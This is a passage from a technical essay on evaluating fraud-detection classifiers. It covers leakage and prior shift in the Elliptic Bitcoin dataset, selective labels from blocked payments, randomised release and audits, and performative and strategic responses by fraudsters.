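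Maganti trained several models on steps 1–34 without showing them the test-period graph, and averaged the main results over ten runs:

| Model | Computes with the links? | F1 on steps 35–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | No | 0.821 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.775 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.689 |
| GAT (learns how much weight each neighbour gets) | Yes | 0.610 |
| Ordinary neural network | No | 0.549 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.53 |
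| GCN (averages neighbours with fixed weights) | Yes | 0.503 |

The random forest does have some information about the graph, because nearly half of the dataset's features summarise a transaction's immediate neighbours.

The neural networks also had an unfair advantage, because Maganti used each network's F1 on the test period to decide when to stop training it. The test labels therefore affected which version of the network produced the reported score. The random forest didn't have this advantage, so its real lead is probably larger than the table shows.

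Maganti presents this ranking as a reversal of the published consensus, but Weber and colleagues reported a similar one in 2019. Their random forest had an F1 of 0.788, compared with 0.720 for their best graph model, and they say they trained their graph network inductively. Maganti quotes their random forest's F1 as 0.64. In *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network*, Elmougy and Liu (2023) also found a random forest best on Elliptic++, an extended version of the dataset. The random forest's precision of 97.5% and recall of 71.9% give an F1 of 0.83.

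### Seeing the test-period graph lowered the score

Maganti measured the effect of exposure by training GraphSAGE with and without it, using the same settings and random seeds. F1 was 0.689 when training used only the training-period graph and 0.294 when it also included the test-period graph. The exposed version caught slightly more frauds, but its precision was 18% instead of 71%. These figures imply that it flagged about 24% of genuine transactions, compared with 2% for the other version. A better threshold would have recovered only some of the loss, because AUC also fell, from 0.928 to 0.846.

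Maganti's explanation is that links between training and test transactions mixed the two periods. That can't be right, because no links cross between time steps, as Maganti states elsewhere in the paper. The periods probably mixed through batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal numbers by their average and spread across all the transactions being processed. In transductive training, a third of those transactions come from the test period. It isn't obvious why this would do so much harm.

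A second experiment makes the result harder to interpret. Maganti trained GraphSAGE with the real links, with the same number of links between random transactions, and with none:

| Links | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.290 | 0.847 |
| Random | 0.380 | 0.886 |
| None | 0.316 | 0.876 |

The network scored higher with random links than with real ones, and Maganti concludes that the real graph is harmful because most neighbours of illicit transactions are legitimate. Maganti describes these runs as inductive, but the version with real links scored 0.290, almost exactly the same as the exposed network. If the runs were in fact exposed, the experiment only shows what links do in a network already impaired by exposure. If they were inductive, then inductive training can also produce a score of 0.29, and something other than exposure may explain the earlier gap of nearly 40 points.

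In a cleaner comparison, however, the real links helped a little. Maganti trained one network with the real links and an identical one without them, using only the training period, then gave each network's internal description of the transactions to a random forest. The forest's F1 was 0.684 with the links and 0.649 without them, but it was much higher (0.823) with the original features alone.

Exposure to the test-period graph can also raise a model's score. An earlier draft of Maganti's paper combined GraphSAGE's descriptions with the original features and reported an F1 of 0.807. When Maganti stopped exposing the network to that graph, F1 fell to 0.699. So a graph model's held-out score can be too high or too low if the model was exposed to the test graph.

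### Features that contain the future

The features contain later information, although Maganti calls the inductive results leakage-free. Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, matched the anonymised transactions to the public ledger and worked out what more than 90% of the features mean. Of the 94 features labelled local in the dataset, only 21 describe the transaction itself. The others summarise the addresses involved, including how much each had sent and received and how long it had been active.

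Elliptic computed these summaries once, at block 575,059 of the ledger. The last transactions in the dataset are from October 2017, around block 488,000, which is about 20 months earlier at Bitcoin's usual pace of one block every ten minutes. If an address made one payment in August 2017 and 500 more in 2018, all of them would count towards the features of the first payment. A time split doesn't remove this leakage, just as it doesn't remove the leakage from a card status that a bank changed after a dispute. Nobody seems to have measured how much the leakage raises scores on these transactions.

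Šafář and colleagues also warn that the same addresses appear in the training and test periods, so a classifier may recognise senders instead of illicit behaviour. Uddin (2026), in *Who Sent It or How It Moved?*, tested this on Elliptic++. With the data split by time, 27% of test transactions had a sender that also appeared in training. A model given only the senders' past labels had an average precision of 0.091, barely above the 0.065 expected from guessing. Adding those labels to the other features raised average precision by 0.008 at most.

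Recognising senders matters a great deal in Elliptic2, another dataset from the same company. Each case is a small group of linked accounts, and its label depends on who sent money into it. Uddin scored each group only by how often its senders had funded suspicious groups in the training data. On a random split, this lookup had an average precision of 0.954, compared with 0.975 for the best learned model. When Uddin kept the senders in the test set mostly separate from those in training, the best model's score fell to about 0.75. Without any information about senders, the score fell from 0.619 to 0.186.

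Uddin attributes the difference to how often senders reappear. Bitcoin addresses are often used only a few times, whereas a sender in Elliptic2 is a cluster of addresses that may fund thousands of groups. Linking Elliptic++ addresses to their owners might therefore reveal more leakage, but Uddin did not test this.

### What a lower fraud rate does to F1

Under prior shift, a lower fraud rate π reduces precision and therefore F1, while recall r and the false-positive rate f stay the same. F1 equals twice the number of frauds caught, divided by the sum of all flagged cases and all frauds. As shares of all cases, this gives

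$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f + \pi}$$

At the training fraud rate of 11.6%, a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% would catch 9,280 of the 11,600 frauds in 100,000 transactions and raise 442 false alarms. Its F1 would be 0.87. At 0.3%, the lowest rate in the test period, it would catch 240 of 300 frauds and raise about 499 false alarms. Its F1 would fall to 0.46, although it would separate frauds from genuine transactions as well as before.

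F1 should therefore drop sharply when the fraud rate collapses. But recall should stay at 80%, and F1 should recover if the fraud rate does. Both predictions can be checked against Maganti's results by time step.

### Scores did not recover with the fraud rate

The fraud rate is 11.1% at step 42, 1.8% at step 43 and 0.3% at step 46. It then rises to 2.6%, 7.6% and 11.8% in the last three steps. The "expected" column below assumes that GraphSAGE keeps the recall and false-positive rate it had at step 35 (83% and about 4.6%) and that only the fraud rate changes:

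| Step | Fraud rate | Frauds | Expected F1 | Reported F1 | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 148 | 0.78 | 0.784 | 83% |
| 38 | 14.7% | 180 | 0.79 | 0.510 | 58% |
| 42 | 11.1% | 116 | 0.76 | 0.346 | 36% |
| 43 | 1.8% | 18 | 0.38 | 0.016 | 6% |
| 46 | 0.3% | 3 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 1% |
| 49 | 11.8% | 112 | 0.77 | 0.027 | 4% |

At step 49 the fraud rate is slightly above its training level, yet GraphSAGE catches only 4% of frauds. Maganti doesn't list step 48 separately, but its F1 can't have been above about 0.15, because the average for steps 43–49 is 0.028. If only the fraud rate had changed, F1 at step 48 would have been 0.70. Recall had also more than halved between steps 35 and 42, before the fraud rate collapsed.

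The reported precision of 2% at step 49 is inconsistent with Maganti's statement that the model almost stops flagging transactions after step 42. To catch 4% of 112 frauds at that precision, the model must have flagged more than 200 transactions, including about a quarter of the genuine ones. Flagging the same number at random would have caught more frauds, because the model flagged genuine transactions at several times the rate of fraudulent ones.

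The step-by-step counts in Maganti's table add up to 1,044 frauds, while the test period has 1,083, and about 2,000 labelled transactions are missing in total. The recall figures are also too low to come from the version of GraphSAGE that scored 0.689, so they probably describe a weaker one. Step 46 has only three frauds, so its recall figure means very little. A single run can only have a recall of 0, 33%, 67% or 100% there, so ten runs can't average 1%. Steps 48 and 49 together have 187 frauds, so chance can't plausibly explain the failure to recover.

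Other researchers found the same pattern. *EasyDGL* (2023) reports that SpikeNet, a model that learns from successive snapshots of a graph, had an F1 on illicit transactions of 0.520 in steps 40–42, 0.005 in steps 43–46 and 0.036 in steps 47–49. Weber and colleagues also found that all their methods performed poorly from step 43 onwards.

The overall score reflects little of this because about three quarters of the test frauds come before step 43. A classifier that caught 95% of those and none of the later ones would have an overall recall of about 72%. Maganti's random forest had roughly that recall, and its score also collapsed after step 42. Its overall F1 of 0.82 combines a period when it worked well with one when it hardly worked at all.

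### A different threshold would not have been enough

AUC provides another check, because prior shift leaves it unchanged. Khaleghpour and McKinney report it in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026). They trained a random forest on steps 1–34, used steps 35–41 for validation and tested it on steps 42–49:

| | Validation, steps 35–41 | Test, steps 42–49 |
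|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| AUC | 0.977 | 0.853 |
| Average precision | 0.925 | 0.537 |

Average precision falls when fraud is rarer, but the effect here is small. The odds of fraud roughly halve between the two periods, which would turn a precision of 92.5% into 86%. The same adjustment at every threshold leaves average precision at 0.86 or above, so the rest of the drop to 0.537 has other causes. One may be that Khaleghpour and McKinney chose the model's settings on the validation data, which probably raised the validation score a little. But their test period includes step 42, before the collapse, so average precision in the later steps was probably below 0.537.

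They also computed features from the graph, using only links that existed at the time of each transaction. A classifier using only these features had an average precision of 0.049, hardly better than guessing, and adding them to the original features made no difference. Excluding future links was sensible, but it could not have had much effect on this dataset because no links join different time steps. The original features still contained the later information about addresses.

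Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, argue that the main problem is outdated thresholds, not declining predictive accuracy. In one test, they retrained a logistic regression before each new step, using the previous ten steps, and weighted a missed fraud 10 or 25 times as heavily as a false alarm. The threshold chosen on the training data often led to about twice as much weighted error as the best threshold in hindsight.

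The choice of threshold clearly matters, but less than this comparison suggests. Someone who chooses the threshold after seeing the labels of three or four frauds can place it just below their scores, which nobody could do in advance. Maganti's results show that GraphSAGE would have performed poorly even with a perfect choice of threshold. With the best threshold for steps 43–49, its F1 was only 0.068, compared with 0.444 for steps 35–42. Its average precision in the later steps was 0.031, about what a random ranking would achieve at their average fraud rate of roughly 3%, and no threshold can make a random ranking useful.

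### A dark market closed

Weber and colleagues point to a specific event at step 43, the sudden closure of a dark market, a website for illegal trade. According to the dates that Šafář and colleagues recovered, the dataset runs from January 2016 to October 2017, which puts the closure in about July 2017. (Maganti wrongly dates these changes to early 2019 and attributes them partly to the fall in cryptocurrency prices in 2018 and 2019.)

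If the market accounted for many of the illicit transactions that the classifiers had learned to recognise, its closure would reduce both the fraud rate and recall. Like the disappearance of counterfeit-card fraud in the earlier example, this would not be pure prior shift. The public labels don't distinguish types of crime, so outside researchers can't test this explanation directly.

The fraud rate may have risen later because criminals moved to other markets. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) found that closing a dark market reduces trading only temporarily. If the new markets handled payments differently, a classifier trained on the old market's transactions would continue to miss fraudulent transactions there even as the fraud rate rose again.

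Maganti's main evidence for prior shift is that the overall distribution of features hardly changed at step 43. But only 18 of the 997 labelled transactions at that step were illicit, so a measure that covers every transaction, such as the population stability index, would hardly change even if all 18 looked completely different from earlier frauds.

Maganti recommends retraining on recent labels. Weber and colleagues had already tried this with a random forest, which they retrained after every test step, optimistically assuming that all the true labels were available immediately. The forest still could not reliably detect new illicit transactions after the closure, probably because there were too few to learn from. By Maganti's counts, steps 43–47 contain 64 frauds, compared with more than 4,200 in the steps before them. A forest trained on all of these would have learned almost entirely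 from the old kinds of fraud. Giving more weight to recent cases might help, but there would still be only 64 of them, spread over five steps.

### A similar drop with a steady fraud rate

Scores can fall just as far when the fraud rate hardly changes. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, classified addresses instead of transactions. Their random forest had an F1 of 0.846 on the usual test for this task, which divides the addresses by their position in the file and so mixes periods together. F1 fell to 0.257 when they trained it on addresses that first appeared in steps 1–34 and tested it on addresses that first appeared later. The fraud rate was 5.4% among the training addresses and 5.3% among the test addresses.

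Logistic regression improved from 0.110 to 0.288 under the same change, so the forest's large advantage disappeared. As in the earlier examples of leakage, the overly easy test had raised the flexible model's score the most.

The drop is smaller for transactions. Uddin's model had an average precision of 0.986 on a random split of Elliptic++ and 0.808 on a time split. The lower fraud rate in the later period would by itself have reduced average precision only to about 0.98.

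Liang and colleagues also recalculated the address features without later information. This changed the features of only 1.45% of training addresses, because most addresses are active very briefly. The forest's F1 rose slightly, to 0.291, but the increase is within the variation between runs. Later information therefore accounts for little of the forest's high score on the original test.

Part of the explanation may be that several features are block numbers, such as the first and last block in which an address appears, and these are in effect dates. When the training and test addresses come from the same periods, a forest can learn that addresses from a certain fortnight are often illicit and use this on the test. With a time split, every test address first appears after the last training block, so such rules would not help even if criminals had not changed their behaviour.

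## How the classifier and the fraudsters change the data

The classifiers in the Bitcoin studies could not influence the transactions they scored, because researchers trained them after the transactions had taken place. But when a classifier in live use blocks a payment, the company never learns whether it was fraudulent, and fraudsters who notice the blocking may change their methods or go elsewhere. Both effects violate the premise that using the classifier leaves the cases unchanged.

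### How a better model can look worse

In the card system described earlier, the bank authorised each payment before the classifier scored it, so the bank could still learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Other companies let the classifier block payments. Nobody disputes a payment that never went through, so blocked payments have no labels. This is the selective labels problem, in which labels exist only for cases that the system's decisions allowed.

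The earlier classifier caught 150 of the 200 frauds in 100,000 payments and raised 250 false alarms. If the company now uses it to block payments, only 99,600 go through, and 50 of them are frauds. The developers then test a new model. It would catch 145 of the 150 frauds that the old model blocks and 20 of the 50 that the old model misses. It would also raise 250 false alarms, 150 of them on payments that the old model blocks.

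| | Frauds caught | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, all payments | 150 of 200 | 75% | 250 | 37.5% |
| New model, all payments | 165 of 200 | 82.5% | 250 | 39.8% |
| New model, payments that went through | 20 of 50 | 40% | 100 | 16.7% |
| Old model, payments that went through | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0 | – |

The new model is better, but only the payments in the last two rows have labels. Its recall on those is 40%, which looks much worse than the old model's original test result of 75%. Testing both models on the payments that went through is no fairer, because those are the ones the old model didn't flag. Its recall there is zero, so even a model that flagged payments at random would beat it.

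The new model can also be worse in reality. If the developers train it on the payments that went through, its training data lacks the 150 frauds that were easiest to recognise. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes this happening at Stripe. A model trained on one year's payments did well in validation and went live. A year later, a new model with the same features and algorithm did much worse in validation, and did badly in production too. Manapat attributes the drop to the first model's blocking. Such drops are often blamed on fraudsters adapting, and Manapat agrees that they adapt, but says this was not the reason for so dramatic a change. Manapat gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

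Researchers outside a company may not know how many transactions it blocked before they received the data. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) quotes a description of one card database in which an earlier detection system had already cut the fraud rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. A classifier that catches 60% of the remaining fraud brings the combined total to 80% of the original fraud, but nobody can tell from the data what the classifier would catch alone.

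Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), who worked with payment data from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, point out in *SR-Fraud* that disputes reveal missed frauds, but the outcome of a wrongly blocked payment stays hidden. So if a rule blocks every payment of a certain kind, the later data contain no frauds of that kind, and a developer might conclude that the rule is useless even though it is still needed.

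Their system estimates the missing outcomes from similar payments. It gives each payment a risk level from 1 to 5 and blocks levels 4 and 5. To judge whether some level-4 payments could safely go through, it uses the fraud rate among comparable level-3 payments, which did go through. This is a form of rejection inference, a term from credit scoring for guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved. The estimate can easily understate fraud among the level-4 payments, since something about them led the model to rate them as riskier.

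In an extreme case, the old system's decisions become the labels. *Argo-Bench* (2026) includes a task, set in a simulated company, of finding couriers who steal orders. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra counted a courier as a thief if the company's risk engine had deactivated the courier or staff had confirmed a theft. Its classifiers reached an AUC of 0.932 on a later period, measured against those same labels. A high score of this kind shows partly that the new classifier agrees with the old engine. If the engine had deactivated honest couriers, a classifier would have gained by repeating the mistake. (The instructions had recommended these labels, and the model's own note called them proxies.)

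### Letting a random few through

Stripe's answer was to release a small random share of the payments that it would normally have blocked. In Manapat's example, the system processes a million payments and blocks those with a score above 50, except that it lets 5% of them through at random:

| | Payments | With known outcome | Known frauds | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
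| Score above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment represents 20 high-scoring payments, so 4,000 frauds among the released payments suggest 80,000 among all high-scoring payments. Precision is 4,000/5,000 = 80%, and recall is 80,000/90,000 = 89%.

The general method is inverse-probability weighting. If payment i has a chance q_i of going through, it gets a weight of 1/q_i when it does. The estimated number of frauds is

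$$\hat F = \sum_{i\ \text{allowed}} \frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

where y_i is 1 for a fraud and 0 for a genuine payment. A fraud with a 5% chance of release contributes 20 one time in 20 and nothing otherwise, which averages 1. The estimate is therefore unbiased, however wrong the classifier's scores may be.

Releasing 5% of payments at every score is wasteful, because the company learns little from releasing payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends releasing many payments just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at a score of 100. The weights then vary with the release probability. Suppose four payments go through. Two have scores below 50 and a weight of 1, and one of these is a fraud. The third is a fraud with a score of 65 and a release probability of 0.2, so it counts as 5 frauds. The fourth is genuine, with a score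 between 50 and 62 and a release probability of 0.25, so it counts as 4 genuine payments. With a threshold of 50, precision is 5/9 = 56% and recall is 5/6 = 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 would increase precision to 100% and leave recall unchanged.

The company can test any number of new models and thresholds on these records, whereas an ordinary live trial compares only the models included in it. The company also applies the same weights when training a new model, so that the training data represents the blocked frauds too.

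*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), from the travel company Booking.com, discusses a simpler version, in which the company approves a control group of payments whatever their score. For insurance claims, which companies investigate rather than block, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes choosing claims at random in proportion to their estimated fraud probability. If one claim has a 40% probability of fraud and nine others have 5% each, the insurer would have a 47% chance of investigating the first and about a 6% chance of investigating each of the others. Always picking the first could teach the insurer the wrong signs of fraud. The proposal still lacks a comparison on real claims, which would need a randomly investigated sample as the ground truth.

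### Why statistics alone cannot replace the release

Estimating performance from selective labels without bounds or further assumptions requires two conditions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calls missing at random and overlap. Missing at random means that, among cases with the same recorded features, the decision to allow a case was unrelated to its outcome. Overlap means that every kind of case had some chance of being allowed.

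Human investigators may violate the first condition because they notice things that the data don't record. An automatic classifier satisfies the first condition, since its decisions depend only on the recorded features, but it violates the second because payments above the threshold have no chance of going through. Releasing payments at random satisfies both conditions.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a medical study, describes a 2017 proposal by Lakkaraju and colleagues to use differences between human decision makers. The same approach could apply to fraud, because lenient investigators allow some payments that strict ones would refuse, and the outcomes of those payments show what the strict ones are preventing. This requires similar cases to reach both kinds of investigator, so it doesn't work when a single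 automatic threshold decides every case.

A company could also fill in missing labels from the model's own probabilities, but this works only while the probabilities stay accurate. Prati and de Faria (2026) tested such a correction on real datasets in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. It recovered recall in some settings but only partly corrected precision and F1. Blocked payments are even harder to correct for because their true labels never arrive, so an error in the probabilities can go unnoticed indefinitely.

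### Variance and cost

If a company blocks F frauds and releases each one independently with probability q, the variance of its estimate of F is F(1−q)/q. In Stripe's example, with F at 80,000 and q at 5%, the standard error is about 1,230 and the margin on recall is only about 0.3 points. In the smaller example, with 150 blocked frauds, the standard error is 53. The company would expect to release seven or eight frauds, and its estimate of the total could easily fall between 45 and 255. With 50 known missed frauds, estimated recall would then be between 47% and 84%. Reducing the margin on recall to five points would take about 700,000 payments.

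The company can reduce this error by combining random release with the model's guesses. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which is about checking automatic judgements of AI systems, uses a standard formula that also works here. As an estimate of the number of frauds among the blocked payments, it is

$$\hat F = \sum_i \left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{q_i}(y_i - m_i)\right]$$

Here m_i is the guessed fraud probability, and R_i is 1 if the company released the payment and 0 otherwise. The formula starts from the guesses and uses the released payments to correct them. It remains unbiased even if the guesses are bad, as long as each guess comes from a model that was not trained on that payment's label.

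Suppose the model gives 100 of the 400 blocked payments a 90% fraud probability and the other 300 a 20% probability, for a total of 150 expected frauds. By chance, the company releases eight payments from the first group, of which seven are frauds, and 12 from the second, of which two are frauds. Simple weighting gives 9 × 20 = 180 frauds. The model's probabilities for the released payments add up to 9.6, so the combined estimate is 150 + 20 × (9 − 9.6) = 138. This corrects for the release of too many of the most suspicious payments. If the model's probabilities are accurate on average, the standard error falls from 53 to 33.

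Very small release probabilities cause a different problem. Stripe's estimates of precision and recall over a moving 90-day window jumped because single payments with a score near 100 and a weight of up to 10,000 shifted the whole estimate when they entered or left the window. If a company's classifier flags 100 frauds with such scores and the company releases each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that it releases none of them, and its estimate then omits them all.

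Manapat suggests calculating error bars with the bootstrap, which recalculates the measures on many random samples drawn with replacement from the released payments. This works for common kinds of payment. But if the company happened to release no payments with the highest scores, none of the samples will contain any, and the error bars will be too narrow.

Payments also come in groups, which violates the method's assumption that they are independent. A thief whose payment fails may try the same card again, and a company that makes a separate random choice for each attempt can release one and block the next. Manapat's solution is to make one random choice for the whole payment session.

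The company loses money on the fraud it lets through on purpose. In Stripe's example, it lets through 4,000 frauds, losing €400,000 if each is worth €100. It also accepts 1,000 genuine payments it would otherwise have refused, which offsets some of the loss. Manapat describes setting a monthly budget for this fraud, such as $10,000, and spending most of it near the threshold, where the classifier is least certain.

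### Random audits

A bank can sometimes find out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent without releasing it, by asking the cardholder. The main cost is then staff time. Similar checks can reveal frauds among approved payments, because a case marked zero is unlabelled, not confirmed as honest, as *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) stresses for audit data generally.

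Even a small random check can reveal errors in measured precision. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a detection method flagged 385 users who were not on the list of known fraudsters. An ordinary evaluation would have counted them all as false alarms. The researchers picked 20 at random and looked them up about 15 months later. The platform had deactivated all 20, and the case notes pointed to payment fraud. If all 20 were fraudsters, at least 86% of the 385 probably were too (with 95% confidence), so the measured precision had been far too low.

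Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks how many random audits a company needs before it can safely let a classifier act alone. Deng proves that past audits are never enough by themselves. The company could see the same payments, scores and past labels whether every payment the classifier is approving today is genuine or every one is fraudulent, so no calculation from that data can tell the two cases apart. The company has to assume some limit on how fast the risk can change.

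Deng's procedure takes an upper confidence limit on the fraud rate among past approvals and adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. If the sum is below the company's limit, the classifier may approve payments on its own. In one example from the IEEE-CIS data, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15 days had found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.3%. The upper confidence limit was 1.906%, and the company's limit was 2%. Deng assumed no change in risk for this example, so the allowance was zero and the procedure allowed automatic approval. If the risk had been rising by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, the allowance would have pushed the sum above the company's limit.

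The audits themselves take up staff time. On the IEEE-CIS data, with labels arriving after three days, the total share of payments that needed human review was:

| Share of payments audited | Share needing human review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Too few audits provide too little evidence to automate much, while too many take more time than automation saves. These experiments simulate audits by revealing labels already in the dataset, so they leave out unanswered calls and wrong verdicts. They also leave out investigators' preference for suspicious cases, which Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected would keep random checks from working.

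Deng's main analysis allowed at most 5% of blocked payments to be genuine. Under that rule, the audits never justified automatic blocking on either of the two card-payment datasets. Companies that block automatically may be accepting a higher error rate, or may not know what theirs is.

### What retraining converges to

Random release and audits reveal the outcomes of payments that people attempt while the classifier is in use, but not which payments fraudsters would have attempted without it. Estimating those requires a description of how people respond to the classifier.

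Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ. With a loss function ℓ that measures how wrong the model is on a case Z, the loss that matters is the average on the data that the model itself brings about, which they call the performative risk:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

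If the company collected the held-out test cases while an old model was in use, the test estimates the new model's loss on D(θ_old) rather than D(θ_new).

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. In this notation, each new model is the best one for the data that its predecessor produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

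- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most β as the parameters or the data change.
- People respond mildly. Changing the parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance, and ε is less than γ/β.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, ten retrainings reduce the distance to at most about a thousandth of its initial value.

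Without these conditions, retraining can cycle between the same models indefinitely. In one of their examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining gives predictions of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Each new model fits the current data perfectly, so its held-out error is zero, but once it is in use its error is as large as possible.

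A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Suppose model A catches 90% of the 1,000 frauds that people attempt while it is in use, so 100 get through. No other model would catch more of those 1,000, so A is stable. Model B would catch 80%, but people would attempt only 200 frauds if it were in use, so 40 would get through. Retraining never replaces A with B, because B does worse on the data that A produced.

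Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close if people respond weakly to the model and the loss doesn't depend too steeply on the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable model is arbitrarily far from the optimal one, and one in which retraining leads to the worst possible model.

For fraud detection, the convergence theorem is mainly useful as a warning. Random forests and boosted trees, which many fraud teams use, don't fit its assumptions, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any assumption fails. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Fraudsters who learn from experience would break this assumption, since the same model could lead to quite different fraud attempts in January and June. The theory further assumes that the company sees the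 outcome of every case, including those it blocked.

### Fraudsters who weigh costs and benefits

Strategic classification describes the response in more detail. The company publishes or reveals a classifier, and each person then changes their features from x to whatever brings the greatest benefit after costs:

$$x_{BR} = \arg\max_{x'}\ \left[u(x',\theta) - c(x',x)\right]$$

The utility u is what the person gains from the classifier's decision, and c is the cost of the change. The true label, fraud or not, stays the same. Performative prediction includes this as a special case, but *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that it makes assumptions about how smoothly the data change with the classifier instead of about what people want.

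Suppose a successful fraud is worth €100 to a thief, and lowering a payment's score by one point costs €20. A thief who knows the threshold will pay to lower the score by up to five points, and will give up on a payment that needs more. If 60 of the 150 frauds that the classifier caught were within five points of the threshold, thieves can now get those 60 through. If they abandon the other 90, 110 frauds remain and the classifier catches none of them, although its held-out test showed a recall of 75%. The deterrence still has value, because all 200 frauds would have succeeded without a classifier.

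Real thieves rarely know the threshold or their exact costs, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The response is also abrupt, because a tiny change in the threshold can make a thief give up. That does not fit well with the smooth response that the convergence theorem requires. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data, but they simulated how borrowers would respond and chose the gains and costs to make that response smooth. Their experiment therefore illustrates the theorem but is not evidence about how borrowers or fraudsters behave.

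### When success looks like failure

Suppose that before a new classifier has any effect on behaviour, fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a day. The classifier catches 95% of them and raises 50 false alarms. Most fraudsters then give up:

| | At launch | After most fraudsters leave |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 50 |
| Caught (95%) | 950 | 47.5 |
| False alarms | 50 | 50 |
| Precision | 95% | 49% |
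| Frauds that get through | 50 | 2.5 |

The company loses a twentieth of what it lost before, but the classifier's precision has halved. A manager who watched only precision might withdraw the classifier. Fraudsters would then return, and if the company restored it, its precision would be high again.

The example assumes that the remaining fraudsters are no better at evading the classifier than the ones who left. If instead the 950 attempts that the classifier caught stop and the 50 that it missed continue, recall and precision both fall to zero, while just as much fraud gets through as before. Attempts fall by 95% in both cases, so the company needs to know how many frauds get through to tell the two cases apart. It usually learns this from disputes, even though blocked payments have no labels.

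In *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*, Yeh, Lee and Pan use a similar example to argue against precision as a measure, and they propose two others. They work at Persona, which sells identity checks.

The fraud capture rate is the share of attacks that a model catches in a curated test set. For selfie checks, Persona divides the set into types of attack, such as AI-generated images, replayed videos and physical masks, and adds new types as it finds them. The rate doesn't depend on how many attackers are active, so a company can compare models over time.

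The false rejection rate is the number of genuine users the classifier rejects, divided by the number of all users. To measure it without checking every case, reviewers start with the highest-scoring live cases and work down until they have found as many genuine users as the company is prepared to reject. With a million users and a limit of 0.1%, they stop at the 1,000th genuine user. If they have found 500 attackers by then, they have checked 1,500 cases instead of a million. The score at that point becomes the threshold, and the capture rate at that threshold is the model's result.

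Both measures would have stayed steady in the example above, which is an advantage over precision. However, the capture rate is recall on a held-out set, and attackers may not use the mix of attacks that Persona chose for that set. An illustration on Persona's page shows capture rates of 98.2% for physical attacks, 99.1% for digital manipulation and 96.5% for identity theft. If attackers all switched from digital manipulation to identity theft, the share of attacks getting through would rise from 0.9% to 3.5%. The lowest rate is therefore at least as important as the average, and no rate covers attacks that are not yet in the set.

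The sorted review also depends on reviewers recognising fakes. If they mistake a convincing fake for a genuine user, they will count it as a false rejection and set the threshold too high. The method suits selfies better than payments, because reviewers can still inspect a rejected selfie but may learn little from the record of a blocked payment about who made it. Yeh and colleagues report large reductions in labelling and steadier results but publish no figures for either.

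### What companies have measured about fraudsters

Nearly everyone who writes about fraud detection says that fraudsters adapt, but few cite measurements. Bolton and Hand wrote in 2002 that criminals change their strategies whenever a detection method becomes known. They also made the less familiar claim that new criminals keep entering, don't know the existing defences, and so use methods that old tools can detect. Both claims are plausible, but Bolton and Hand gave no data for either. The second would help explain why the classifier that was never updated in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' study lost so little performance over ten months. It would also be a reason to keep old kinds of fraud in the training data.

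The Coinbase study measured how fraud changed but not why. Weekly frauds in its test data ranged from 38 to 103, except in one week, which had 235, including 206 from a single coordinated attack. A periodically retrained classifier caught only nine percentage points more of that attack than one that was never retrained, because its latest training data came from before the attack. A language model that compared each payment with the user's recent history caught 38 points more than the never-retrained classifier, without having seen any labelled examples of the attack. The attack shows how suddenly fraud can change, but it is not evidence that the attackers were responding to the classifier, since they may have known nothing about it.

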